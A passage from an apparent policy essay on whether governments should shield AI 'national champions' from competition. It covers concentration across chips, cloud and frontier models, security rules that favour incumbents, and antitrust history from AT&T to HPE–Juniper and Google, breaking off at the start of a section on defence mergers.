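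This argument applies to AI only if subsidised rivals are taking business from domestic companies and size is what helps a company survive. The United States did lose much of its solar panel production to subsidised competitors. In AI, Chinese developers receive 89 per cent of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. But according to Yue's account of the Menlo figures, these models make up only 4 per cent of business spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total is below 4 per cent.

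If that share grew, the government could subsidise the whole domestic industry or restrict the foreign products. Protecting OpenAI from an American start-up would not counter Chinese subsidies.

### How concentrated is the market?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two largest merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10, and the HHI rises to 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies. Four equal companies score only 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

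The table applies this formula to the main layers of the AI industry. Where only the largest firms' market shares are available, it gives the lowest HHI consistent with those shares.

| Layer | Measure | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC 75% | At least 5,600 |
| AI chip design | High-end data-centre chips, November 2026 | Nvidia about 80% | At least 6,400 |
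| AI chip design | Computing power supplied, November 2026 | Nvidia about 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Cloud computing | Business spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |
| Frontier models | Business spending, September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,100 |
| Applications (coding tools) | Business spending, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI 70% together | At least 2,450 |

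#### Chips

TSMC's share comes from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). It covers only companies that make chips to other firms' designs, which leaves out Intel and Samsung. Both could become alternatives to TSMC for advanced AI chips, so the figure somewhat overstates how few options there are.

Nvidia's share of AI chips depends heavily on the measure. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, reports industry estimates of around 80 per cent of high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about 60 per cent. Google's own chips probably explain much of the gap, because Google has used most of them itself and they hardly appear in sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures these chips in both computing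 power and dollars, but it values them at what Google pays its suppliers, so Google looks smaller in dollars than in computing power.

Nvidia's software, CUDA, makes it harder for customers to switch to another company's chips, even cheaper or faster ones. CUDA supplies ready-made code for Nvidia's chips, and a company that has built its products on that code must rewrite much of its work to switch.

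#### Cloud computing

Cloud computing is the least concentrated layer in the table. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share had risen from 61 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so the latest figure reverses two years of growth.

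But these figures cover all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting. Ownership of AI chips looks more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They keep some of it for their own models and products, so not all of it is available to rent.

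#### Frontier models

Concentration has risen fastest in the market for models, where the HHI rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in the year to September 2026. The earlier figure is based on Anthropic having 40 per cent of business spending, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These shares are Menlo's estimates and cover payments by companies whose own software sends requests to a model. Menlo drew on a survey of almost 400 American executives, and it profits if Anthropic looks successful.

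The firms rank differently on other measures. In August 2026 VentureBeat, a technology publication, asked companies which platform they mainly used to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the 162 that named one, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic, as Marshall (2026) reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

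xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most popular model in the first week of December 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It handled about 12 per cent of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). All these measures also largely miss the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots at home. Together, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly dominate business spending, but it is much less clear that any one of them dominates AI.

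#### Applications

Businesses spend about $77 billion a year on AI applications, $34 billion of it on coding tools. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 70 per cent of the coding market. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that one of the two is well ahead, so the true HHI is higher than the table's minimum. General chatbots and office assistants account for another $25 billion. The rest is spread across many industries, such as law and robotics, each with its own competitors.

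#### Links between the layers

Separate figures for each layer don't show the ties between them. Google's business runs from chips to the email and search services that use its models, and it could charge competing developers more for compute than it charges itself. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and OpenAI promised to buy Nvidia chips as part of its deal. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that such deals give companies a stake in the success of particular customers, and that trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others.

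### Evidence of competition

ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*, based on testimony to Congress in 2025, describes chips, cloud computing and models as competitive and calls strict antitrust enforcement premature. OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers that overtook much richer companies. Since the testimony, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have entered the top ten cloud providers. Google's share of business spending on models more than halved in a year, even though it is one of the world's richest companies.

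Prices have also fallen. Open-weight models cost American businesses about $0.13 per million tokens on average, roughly a third of the price a year earlier, while closed models cost about $0.70. Open-weight models' share of the tokens these businesses used rose from 11 to 19 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. At these prices, 19 per cent of tokens comes to about 4 per cent of spending. An HHI based on spending therefore gives little weight to cheap competitors, although they may be stopping the leaders from charging more.

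Google is becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia in chips. Its partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). In October OpenAI said it planned to buy the chips, and Oracle began offering them to customers. Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion in computing commitments tied to them in its filing for a stock market listing (Parekh, 2026, *Google’s TPU Moment*). This weakens Nvidia but makes Anthropic and OpenAI more dependent on a company whose models compete with theirs.

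Large customers may also limit the leading firms' power. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Customers that important have more bargaining power than small firms, and they have good reason to test competitors' models.

The industry is still less open than ITIF suggested. Nvidia had 75 per cent of its revenue left after direct production costs in its 2025 financial year. That margin is hard to sustain under strong competition, although the worldwide chip shortage also helped. Prices have fallen for the abilities models had last year, but the best model may still be expensive. The evidence shows strong competition among a few very large companies, with some cheaper models trailing theirs. The leading American companies don't currently seem to need government protection to survive.

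### How security rules can keep newcomers out

A government can create national champions unintentionally through security rules, even if they apply equally to every company. Suppose that guarding a frontier model to the required standard costs $100 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $200 million, and it may stop the start-up from training such a model. There is little published evidence on how large this effect is in AI, and for now the cost of compute probably keeps out far more companies than the cost of security.

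Security clearances favour companies that already work for the government. An American company needs a sponsor to get permission to handle classified information on its premises. The sponsor must be a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance, and it normally sponsors a company because it has classified work for that company to do. A newcomer therefore usually has to line up classified work before it can get the clearance needed to do it.

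Limits on who can use a model can have a similar effect. Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only to approved users, so they could strengthen their defences against hackers. Gertz and Kilcrease cite this as an example of how tight control can reduce misuse. But a small security company that wasn't approved would have to compete against companies with a much better tool.

Some measures block a low-cost way to enter the market. One such way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, often against the terms of service. The White House announced an initiative in April 2026 to counter the distillation of American models, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said that Chinese companies were doing it. If the initiative works, it will slow down competitors and leave the leading firms facing less competition, but it could also prevent domestic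 start-ups from using distillation.

The most direct way to favour a few firms is to give them priority for scarce resources. TSMC can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand, and data centres wait for permits and electricity. A "DX" rating like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would move some AI projects to the front of the queue. Everyone behind them would wait longer, including companies that might have become their competitors.

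Security measures don't always help the leading firms. The government's intervention in June 2026 delayed frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave their competitors a little time to catch up. Officials can also write rules that spare small companies. California's law on frontier models puts its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Security can be a reason to add suppliers. Because so much chip production depends on Taiwan, TSMC is building factories in the United States and Japan, which have also supported Intel and Rapidus, respectively, as possible alternatives. The Pentagon's instruction to buy AI systems with replaceable parts has a similar purpose, since a supplier that the military can replace has less power over it.

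### The United States, China and Europe

The United States has no official list of AI champions. It mostly relies on companies that investors and customers have already made large, and helps them with contracts, permits and diplomacy. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which favoured a small group of companies but kept them competing with each other. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, describes the Trump administration as choosing to boost Silicon Valley's leading companies. It also cites the American visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed rules for large technology companies. A government can protect its companies from foreign regulators in this way while still leaving them to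 compete at home.

In 2017 China's science ministry made Baidu its national champion for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. By 2019 the list had grown to 15 companies, including SenseTime and Huawei. Each was supposed to build a platform that smaller companies could use, so the policy was meant to spread technology as well as reward the largest firms.

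This didn't protect them from the state. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell through its competitors. That July they blocked Tencent from merging China's two largest video-game streaming sites. The government wanted strong technology companies, but not ones that could dominate their markets or challenge its authority. It has since become friendlier to them.

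DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, were not on the list because neither existed when the ministry drew it up. Moonshot now receives 61 per cent of American business spending on open-weight models, compared with 3 per cent for Alibaba.

China's support for a champion is more obvious in chips, where Huawei is central to the country's effort to do without American suppliers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the two companies will develop programming tools together, according to Koh. Some of Huawei's protection from competition comes from American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

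Some European governments have wanted to create corporate champions for years. After the European Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, France and Germany called for merger rules that would make it easier to form European companies of global size. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also argued that competition policy should give more weight to innovation and scale. Meanwhile, the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts the conduct of the largest platforms, most of them American.

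Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the obvious candidate for a European champion in AI. The Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Scale is a better argument for helping Mistral than for helping OpenAI, because Mistral's foreign competitors already have the customers to spread their costs over. But Nvidia is also an investor in Mistral, and Mistral needs American-designed chips. A European champion in models would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies in only one layer of the industry.

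### Middle powers

The Bennett School essay argues that talk of an arms race is misleading for the United States and China, and harmful for everyone else. A few American and Chinese companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for customers, and people then treat it as a fight between the two countries. For middle powers such as Britain, India or Vietnam, this turns AI policy into a question of which side to join.

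According to the essay, these governments should instead study their place in international supply chains. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and no country makes everything that AI needs. A middle power can find out where it depends on a single supplier, support open-weight models as an alternative, and use public contracts to give domestic companies their first large customer. Vietnam supports its leading technology company, FPT, and research on Vietnamese-language models, while also working with foreign partners.

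In this view, competition policy is part of security, because a country with only one supplier is vulnerable if that supplier fails or refuses to sell. The essay criticises Britain for choosing AI as an industry in which to grow domestic companies while signalling that it would enforce competition rules less vigorously against the dominant technology companies that British newcomers would have to compete with.

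The essay is more convincing about dependence than about the race. It dismisses predictions of imminent superintelligence as fanciful, but if they were right, a sensible mix of suppliers would give a middle power little security. Joining a side wouldn't guarantee access either. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, customers in allied countries had no say. Those that could switch to another company's model were better placed.

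## When has national security overridden antitrust law?

American antitrust law forbids monopolisation, collusion and mergers that harm competition, and it makes no exception for national champions. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that the society's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court held that judges should ask how a practice affects competition, not whether it serves some other good purpose. By the same reasoning, a company that illegally monopolises a market can't defend itself by showing that it also supplies the military.

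A company whose only defence against an antitrust case is national security may still escape, because the government chooses which cases to bring and when to settle them. But it has to persuade someone in the government to be lenient, whereas a company with a valid legal defence can win in court whatever the Justice Department wants.

### Where a security claim can enter a case

Two agencies enforce the federal antitrust laws, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and either can decide not to sue. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* describes how the War and Navy Departments complained during the Second World War that antitrust investigations were disrupting arms production. President Roosevelt suspended most enforcement from March 1942 until June 1945. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Antitrust Division,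 tried to prosecute railways for price-fixing anyway. The administration blocked the prosecution, and Arnold resigned.

The government can settle an antitrust suit through a consent decree, in which a judge turns the company's promises into a binding order. Since 1974 the Tunney Act has required the judge to decide first whether the decree is in the public interest. Congress passed the act after accusations that the conglomerate ITT had won a lenient settlement from the Nixon administration by offering to help pay for the Republican convention.

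The judge's review is mainly about competition. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), Judge Casey Pitts asked whether national security was relevant to the public interest decision. The Justice Department's lawyer replied that it was not, although it might have been in the background when the Attorney General decided to settle.

Security can also affect the remedy. In 2019 the FTC won a case against Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, and a judge ordered the company to change how it licensed its patents. The Justice Department, in an unusual move, opposed the FTC, arguing that the order would reduce Qualcomm's research spending and weaken the United States against China in 5G mobile networks. An appeals court put the order on hold, citing these security concerns among its reasons, and in August 2020 it reversed the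 judgment on ordinary antitrust grounds. Judges may therefore consider a security claim when deciding whether an order should take effect, even though the claim doesn't excuse the conduct.

The president can intervene at any stage. In 1984 President Reagan told the Justice Department to stop a criminal investigation into whether airlines had conspired to ruin Laker Airways, a low-fare British airline. Britain had objected strongly and was refusing to approve lower fares for American airlines. Presidents can also grant a formal exemption under the Defense Production Act, which lets them approve agreements between competitors for national security reasons. President Truman used it in the early 1950s to let oil companies jointly supply Europe during a boycott of Iranian oil.

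### The GovAI study

Cullen O'Keefe published the study in July 2020 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford University, while working on policy at OpenAI. O'Keefe searched legal and historical writing, and some court records, for American cases with substantial published discussion of how security had influenced enforcement. The study describes eleven, from the prosecution of German saboteurs in 1916 to a 2015 proposal that the Pentagon review defence mergers itself. For each one, O'Keefe recorded whether the government sued or held back, whether the president took part, whether the security concern was about the same conduct as the antitrust complaint, and whether security and economic considerations conflicted, which they did in seven cases.

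O'Keefe first concludes that national security has been a factor in antitrust enforcement many times over the past century. It did not always help the companies involved. In the 1920s, Standard Oil and the German chemical company IG Farben agreed to stay out of each other's markets. After Japan cut off America's main supply of natural rubber, the Justice Department sued, and a 1942 settlement required Standard Oil's joint ventures with IG Farben to license their synthetic rubber patents for free for the rest of the war.

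The study also concludes that the government rarely uses an antitrust suit to pursue an unrelated security goal. O'Keefe found only one example. In 1953 the Justice Department had grounds to sue United Fruit, which sold nearly 65 per cent of America's bananas, but senior officials had the suit postponed because Guatemala's left-wing government was seizing the company's land. An American-backed coup removed that government in 1954. The State Department then wanted to show that the US government did not serve United Fruit's interests, so the suit went ahead and ended in a modest settlement.

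The president settled the disagreement between antitrust and security officials in five of the seven conflicts. In 1952, President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven large oil companies against the advice of his security advisers. He later reduced it to a civil case because the State Department wanted the same companies to help resolve a crisis in Iran. President Eisenhower's Justice Department then removed the companies' oil production from the complaint.

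The evidence is weaker for the remaining conclusion, that economics has gained weight over time. Security generally prevailed in all four conflicts that began between 1943 and 1972, but in only one of the three after that. Economics prevailed in the other two, but one of those was over the 2015 proposal, when the Pentagon wanted stricter control of mergers and gave up. In the six cases where security or foreign policy favoured leniency, companies got it in all but AT&T's, although the reason for leniency in one case, over a uranium cartel, is partly a guess.

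O'Keefe warns that the sample is small and that the trend might reverse if security became as pressing as it was in the mid-twentieth century. The search also favoured cases in which security affected the outcome, since those are the ones people write about. It can't show how often companies made a security argument without success.

### AT&T: 1956 and 1982

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued both companies for monopolising telephone equipment and asked a court to separate them. Greene's account of what followed, in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, relies largely on a 1959 congressional investigation.

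In February 1952, during the Korean War, the head of AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, asked the Defense Secretary to help get the case suspended until the war ended. The Attorney General refused. AT&T tried again when Eisenhower took office in 1953. AT&T's general counsel wrote in a memo that the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, had told him that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterwards the new Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had drafted, warning that splitting off Western Electric would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

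The Defense Department did depend on AT&T. The company built missiles, managed the Sandia weapons laboratory and would soon receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, according to History of Computer Communications.

The two sides settled in January 1956, and a judge approved the agreement after a brief hearing. AT&T kept Western Electric but promised to stay out of every business except regulated communications and to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the Federal Communications Commission had also told the Justice Department that separating the companies was unnecessary, so AT&T had support beyond the Defense Department. The agreement kept AT&T out of the computer business, which its managers considered little loss.

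The 1956 settlement is one of the clearest cases of a security claim protecting a dominant company. O'Keefe's study doesn't include it, but the case would support O'Keefe's view that security mattered more in those years.

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time over telephone services as well as equipment. The trial began in January 1981, just before Reagan became president. His Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was "the most important communication net we have to service our strategic systems". He said he had written to the Attorney General to urge the department to drop the suit. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, continued the case anyway, and Reagan sided with him.

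The argument that had worked in 1956 failed this time, probably because different people were hearing it. Brownell had wanted to get rid of the case from the start, while Baxter wanted to win it and had the president's support. Baxter was also in a stronger position because a trial was under way and the judge, Harold Greene, refused in September 1981 to dismiss the case.

AT&T agreed to a break-up on 8 January 1982, about two weeks before it was due to finish presenting its evidence. It would give up the 22 operating companies that provided its local telephone service, and the government would lift the 1956 restrictions. The agreement also required the separated companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, which addressed part of Weinberger's concern.

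The Justice Department and AT&T tried to avoid a Tunney Act review by presenting the deal as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous" and insisted on a review, which drew more than 600 comments. He approved the break-up that August after requiring some changes.

The break-up took effect in January 1984. The 22 local companies became seven regional ones, which held about three-quarters of the old system's assets, according to American Heritage. Competition lowered long-distance prices, and AT&T was free to sell computers. In an emergency, military planners now had to coordinate several companies instead of relying on one. Bell Laboratories lost the telephone revenue that had paid for much of its research and shrank considerably, especially after AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996. People still dispute whether the country gained or lost technologically,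 but the communications failure that Weinberger feared did not happen.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell the equipment and software that run wireless networks in large organisations. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal in January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Pitts's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

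#### The evidence on competition

HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest suppliers in this American market. Together with Cisco, the largest, they held over 70 per cent of it. Juniper's share in North America had grown from 1.7 per cent in 2019 to 10.7 per cent in 2024, after it bought Mist, a start-up that used AI to find faults in networks. HPE responded with an internal campaign called "Beat Mist".

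When two companies merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares. HPE had about 16 per cent and Juniper 10.7 per cent, so the increase was roughly 2 × 16 × 10.7 = 342. The government's expert calculated an increase of 343, to 3,874, and HPE's expert calculated an increase of 331, to 3,364. Under the government's 2023 guidelines, officials presume a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, to a total above 1,800.

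The government could still have lost. The merged company would have had about 27 per cent of the market, and the Supreme Court's 1963 presumption against mergers starts at 30 per cent. HPE also argued that it needed Juniper to compete with Cisco, which was much larger than either company.

#### The security contacts and the settlement

HPE hired three well-connected lobbyists. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on national security. On 21 May 2025, Schwartz and HPE's chief operating and legal officer, John Schultz, met the deputy director of the CIA and the Pentagon's head of policy. Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director, and Schultz spoke to the chief information officer of the National Security Agency.

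Meanwhile the Antitrust Division was demanding that HPE sell Juniper's wireless business. On 5 June the division's head, Gail Slater, told HPE she did not accept that creating a national champion would make the country safer. HPE later told the court it had worried that the division "was not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". The company went to Slater's superiors, the leaders of the Justice Department, who took over the talks and settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

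HPE kept Juniper's wireless business. It agreed to sell its own Instant On business, which had about 0.1 per cent of the market, and to license some of Juniper's AI software to a competitor. In July the department dismissed two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he had since heard the dismissals were punishment for objecting to the settlement. Slater resigned in February 2026.

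#### What the judge found and what the states alleged

Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case to oppose the settlement. Their lawyers obtained documents and testimony that revealed most of these contacts. The states alleged that political connections had decided the outcome, and quoted Alford's accusation that two senior officials had "perverted justice". They also argued that the government had a very strong case and that the concessions were nearly worthless.

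Pitts agreed with part of this. He found that the Justice Department's leaders had overridden the Antitrust Division's staff, that the merger might well reduce competition, and that the concessions would be of limited help. He also found that HPE had violated the Tunney Act by not disclosing its contacts with security officials, and that the department had violated it by not disclosing the other remedies it had considered. HPE had argued that its talks with the CIA and the Pentagon were not about the settlement, but Pitts pointed out that the law covers any communication relevant to a settlement.

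He nevertheless approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. The states had by then uncovered what HPE and the department had failed to disclose, so he judged that the failures had done no lasting harm. If he had refused, the government might have lost at trial or dropped the case, leaving no remedy. Pitts did not rule on whether improper influence had produced the settlement, which he held was a matter for separate legal or political action. He left the states free to challenge the merger themselves. HPE maintains that it acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* (2026).

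#### How much the security claim mattered

Pitts gave security no weight when he decided that the settlement was in the public interest, though it may have mattered a good deal in the department's decision to settle. HPE raised the issue with the department's chief of staff on 18 June, and the CIA's director and other intelligence officials expressed support for the company around that time.

But the same meeting covered the coming trial and HPE's fear of an activist investor, and HPE's lobbyists had political connections as well as security arguments. The available evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced the outcome. No one had to show publicly that the merger would make the country safer. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, told the department that the merger would make the country less safe by leaving it with fewer suppliers of network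 technology.

The HPE case resembles the AT&T settlement of 1956. Both companies enlisted defence officials, and both times the Justice Department gave up the sale it had wanted and accepted licences instead. The Tunney Act did not change the result, but it helped expose the lobbying sooner. Congress took three years to expose how AT&T had won its settlement, whereas the states exposed HPE's lobbying before a judge had approved the deal.

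### Champions or chokepoints

In April 2025 Slater said that some technology companies were making similar claims, describing themselves as "de facto, quasi national champions" in AI and asking the government not to enforce antitrust law against them for now. PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025) quotes her reply that national security is "not a defense in the antitrust laws". She said that accepting it as one would amount to exempting these companies from the law.

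She argued that the United States had enforced antitrust law during the Second World War and had broken up AT&T during the Cold War, which she credited with creating the wireless industry. The AT&T example supports her argument well, but the wartime example does not, because Roosevelt suspended most enforcement for more than three years.

Slater went further in a speech at Georgetown University that September, while she still ran the division. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said, meaning that a dominant company may block new technology in a country that relies on it. PYMNTS's *Slater Warns Monopolies Endanger US Security* (2025) reports that she cited the administration's defence of the HPE deal as an example of using fear of foreign rivals to justify a merger. This was unusual criticism from an official whose own department was asking a court to approve the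 HPE settlement.

Some legal scholars think American antitrust law takes too little account of state-backed foreign companies. They don't necessarily want a security exemption, because courts could consider such companies under existing law. A court can include foreign sellers when it measures a market. In 2004 a judge allowed Oracle to buy a competing software company, partly because the German company SAP could easily win American customers. Courts can also give more weight to the lower costs that come with size.

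Their best example is predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors. Since the 1980s the Supreme Court has required proof that the seller could expect to recover its losses later by raising prices. That makes sense for a private company. But suppose a Chinese manufacturer sells a device for $80 that costs $100 to make, and its government covers the $20 loss to help Chinese companies dominate the industry. The manufacturer never has to raise its price, so an American competitor it drives out of business may have no claim.

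Changing that rule would help American companies against subsidised competitors without letting them buy each other, so it is compatible with Slater's position. Counting foreign sellers in merger cases is harder, because they have to be a real option for customers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concludes from the blocked Siemens-Alstom merger that a supplier abroad may not restrain prices at home if security or purchasing rules keep it out. The same reasoning applies to wireless networks. Huawei makes equipment similar to HPE's, but the United States has barred new Huawei products since 2022. A government can't exclude a Chinese supplier for security reasons and then approve a merger on the grounds that the supplier provides competition at home.

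### Google

Google has lost two large antitrust cases over its core businesses. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In March 2025 Google urged the department to drop that request and said publicly that the proposed remedies would harm the American economy and national security. That month the department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it kept pressing for the sale of Chrome.

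Google also argued publicly that selling Chrome would endanger users' privacy and security, according to Wccftech's *A Judge Decides It’s An “Overreach” To Require Google To Divest Chrome*. That argument is about protecting people's data and doesn't depend on competition with China. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group that favours lower taxes, later argued that forcing Google to share its entire search index could have created national security risks, but this was not a finding of the court.

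Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he refused to order the sale of Chrome or a possible later sale of the Android operating system. Instead, Google may no longer make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and must share some search data with qualified competitors.

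The second case concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google's business in this technology was an illegal monopoly, and planned hearings on remedies for that autumn, the ABA Journal reported. National security doesn't appear to have played a significant part in Google's defence. A national security argument would be difficult to make, since the armed forces have little obvious stake in who runs auctions for web advertisements.

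Google therefore got much of what it wanted in the search case, including keeping Chrome, but apparently not because of national security. Mehta wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome or Android to carry out its illegal restraints. MLex identifies new competition from AI companies such as OpenAI as the most important reason, quoting his remark that "GenAI changed the course of this case". People had begun asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

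## Do protected firms make a country more secure?

The American defence industry is an unusually direct test of whether a few large firms make a country safer. The government encouraged its weapons makers to merge in the 1990s and has depended on the merged companies ever since.

### Defence mergers after 1993

Defence budgets shrank when the Cold War ended, and the Pentagon had more contractors than it could keep busy. In 1993 the Defense Secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of the largest companies to a dinner, where his deputy, William Perry, warned them that many of their firms would not survive on their own. Executives later called the dinner the "Last Supper". The Pentagon agreed to reimburse some merger costs, such as those of closing a duplicate factory, if it expected the merger to save it money overall. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell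 Douglas in 1997.

In February 2022 the Defense Department reported that the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. (A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires other companies to supply parts.) The five are Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the company now called RTX. The number of firms making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, and the number making fixed-wing aircraft from 8 to 3.

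The headline figure is slightly exaggerated. Some of the 51 were divisions that companies such as IBM and General Electric chose to sell, and firms outside the five, such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, still win prime contracts. But the figures for missiles and aircraft leave little doubt that the Pentagon has far fewer companies to choose from.

#### What the mergers did to prices

In a 2020 paper, the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan studied how these mergers affected Pentagon purchasing. They used the fact that each merger affected some product markets much more than others. A merger of two radar makers, for example, makes the radar market more concentrated but doesn't change the market for boots. Carril and Duggan predicted the effect on each market from the companies' shares before they merged, because a company can also gain share later by making a better product, and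 they didn't want to confuse that with the effect of a merger.

In markets where mergers raised concentration, the Pentagon spent a larger share of its money through contracts that had only one bidder or no competition. It also moved from fixed-price contracts towards "cost-plus" ones, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee. If a missile that should cost $1 million ends up costing $1.3 million, the company pays the extra $300,000 under a fixed-price contract, but the government pays it under a cost-plus contract.

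Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapons systems or in total spending in the affected markets. They infer that the Pentagon's power as the main and often only buyer kept the merged companies from charging more.

Critics of the mergers would expect higher prices, while the Pentagon had hoped for savings, so the absence of a price increase doesn't fully support either side. If the Pentagon avoided higher prices because contractors had nobody else to sell to, it can't count on the same protection with AI companies, which earn most of their money from other customers.

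#### What the mergers did to supply

Security depends not only on prices but also on whether a country can replace the weapons it fires in a war. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Ammo*, write that the US-Israeli war against Iran severely depleted American stocks of air-defence interceptors and precision-guided munitions, which will take years to rebuild. They conclude that the United States lacks the industrial capacity to produce weapons on the scale needed to deter China.

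Nobody has shown that the mergers caused the munitions shortage, although companies that close duplicate factories have less spare capacity. Doshi and colleagues point to long production times and shortages of materials and workers, which would slow production whether there were thirteen missile makers or three. The Pentagon also spent decades ordering too few munitions to keep extra production lines open. The mergers probably made the shortage harder to fix, because a buyer with three suppliers has few places to send an urgent order.

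The government has since changed its mind about consolidation, but judges were sceptical even at the time. *National Security and Competition* (McLaughlin, 2024) describes several cases from the 1980s and 1990s in which courts found either that the security argument for a defence merger was too speculative to outweigh the loss of competition or that the merger itself would harm security. In 1992, for instance, a judge stopped Alliant Techsystems from buying the ammunition business of its only competitor in 120-millimetre tank rounds.

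The Pentagon also gets more warning of mergers now. Until a law of December 2023, companies had no legal duty to send it the merger notices they filed with antitrust agencies. According to McDermott's *DoW increasing M&A oversight with HSR filing obligation*, the Pentagon told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had counted about 400 deals among defence companies. In July 2026 the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advised clients that a deal leaving the military with a single supplier of a critical component could face a challenge even if antitrust enforcement was relaxed elsewhere.

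### Competition inside a protected industry

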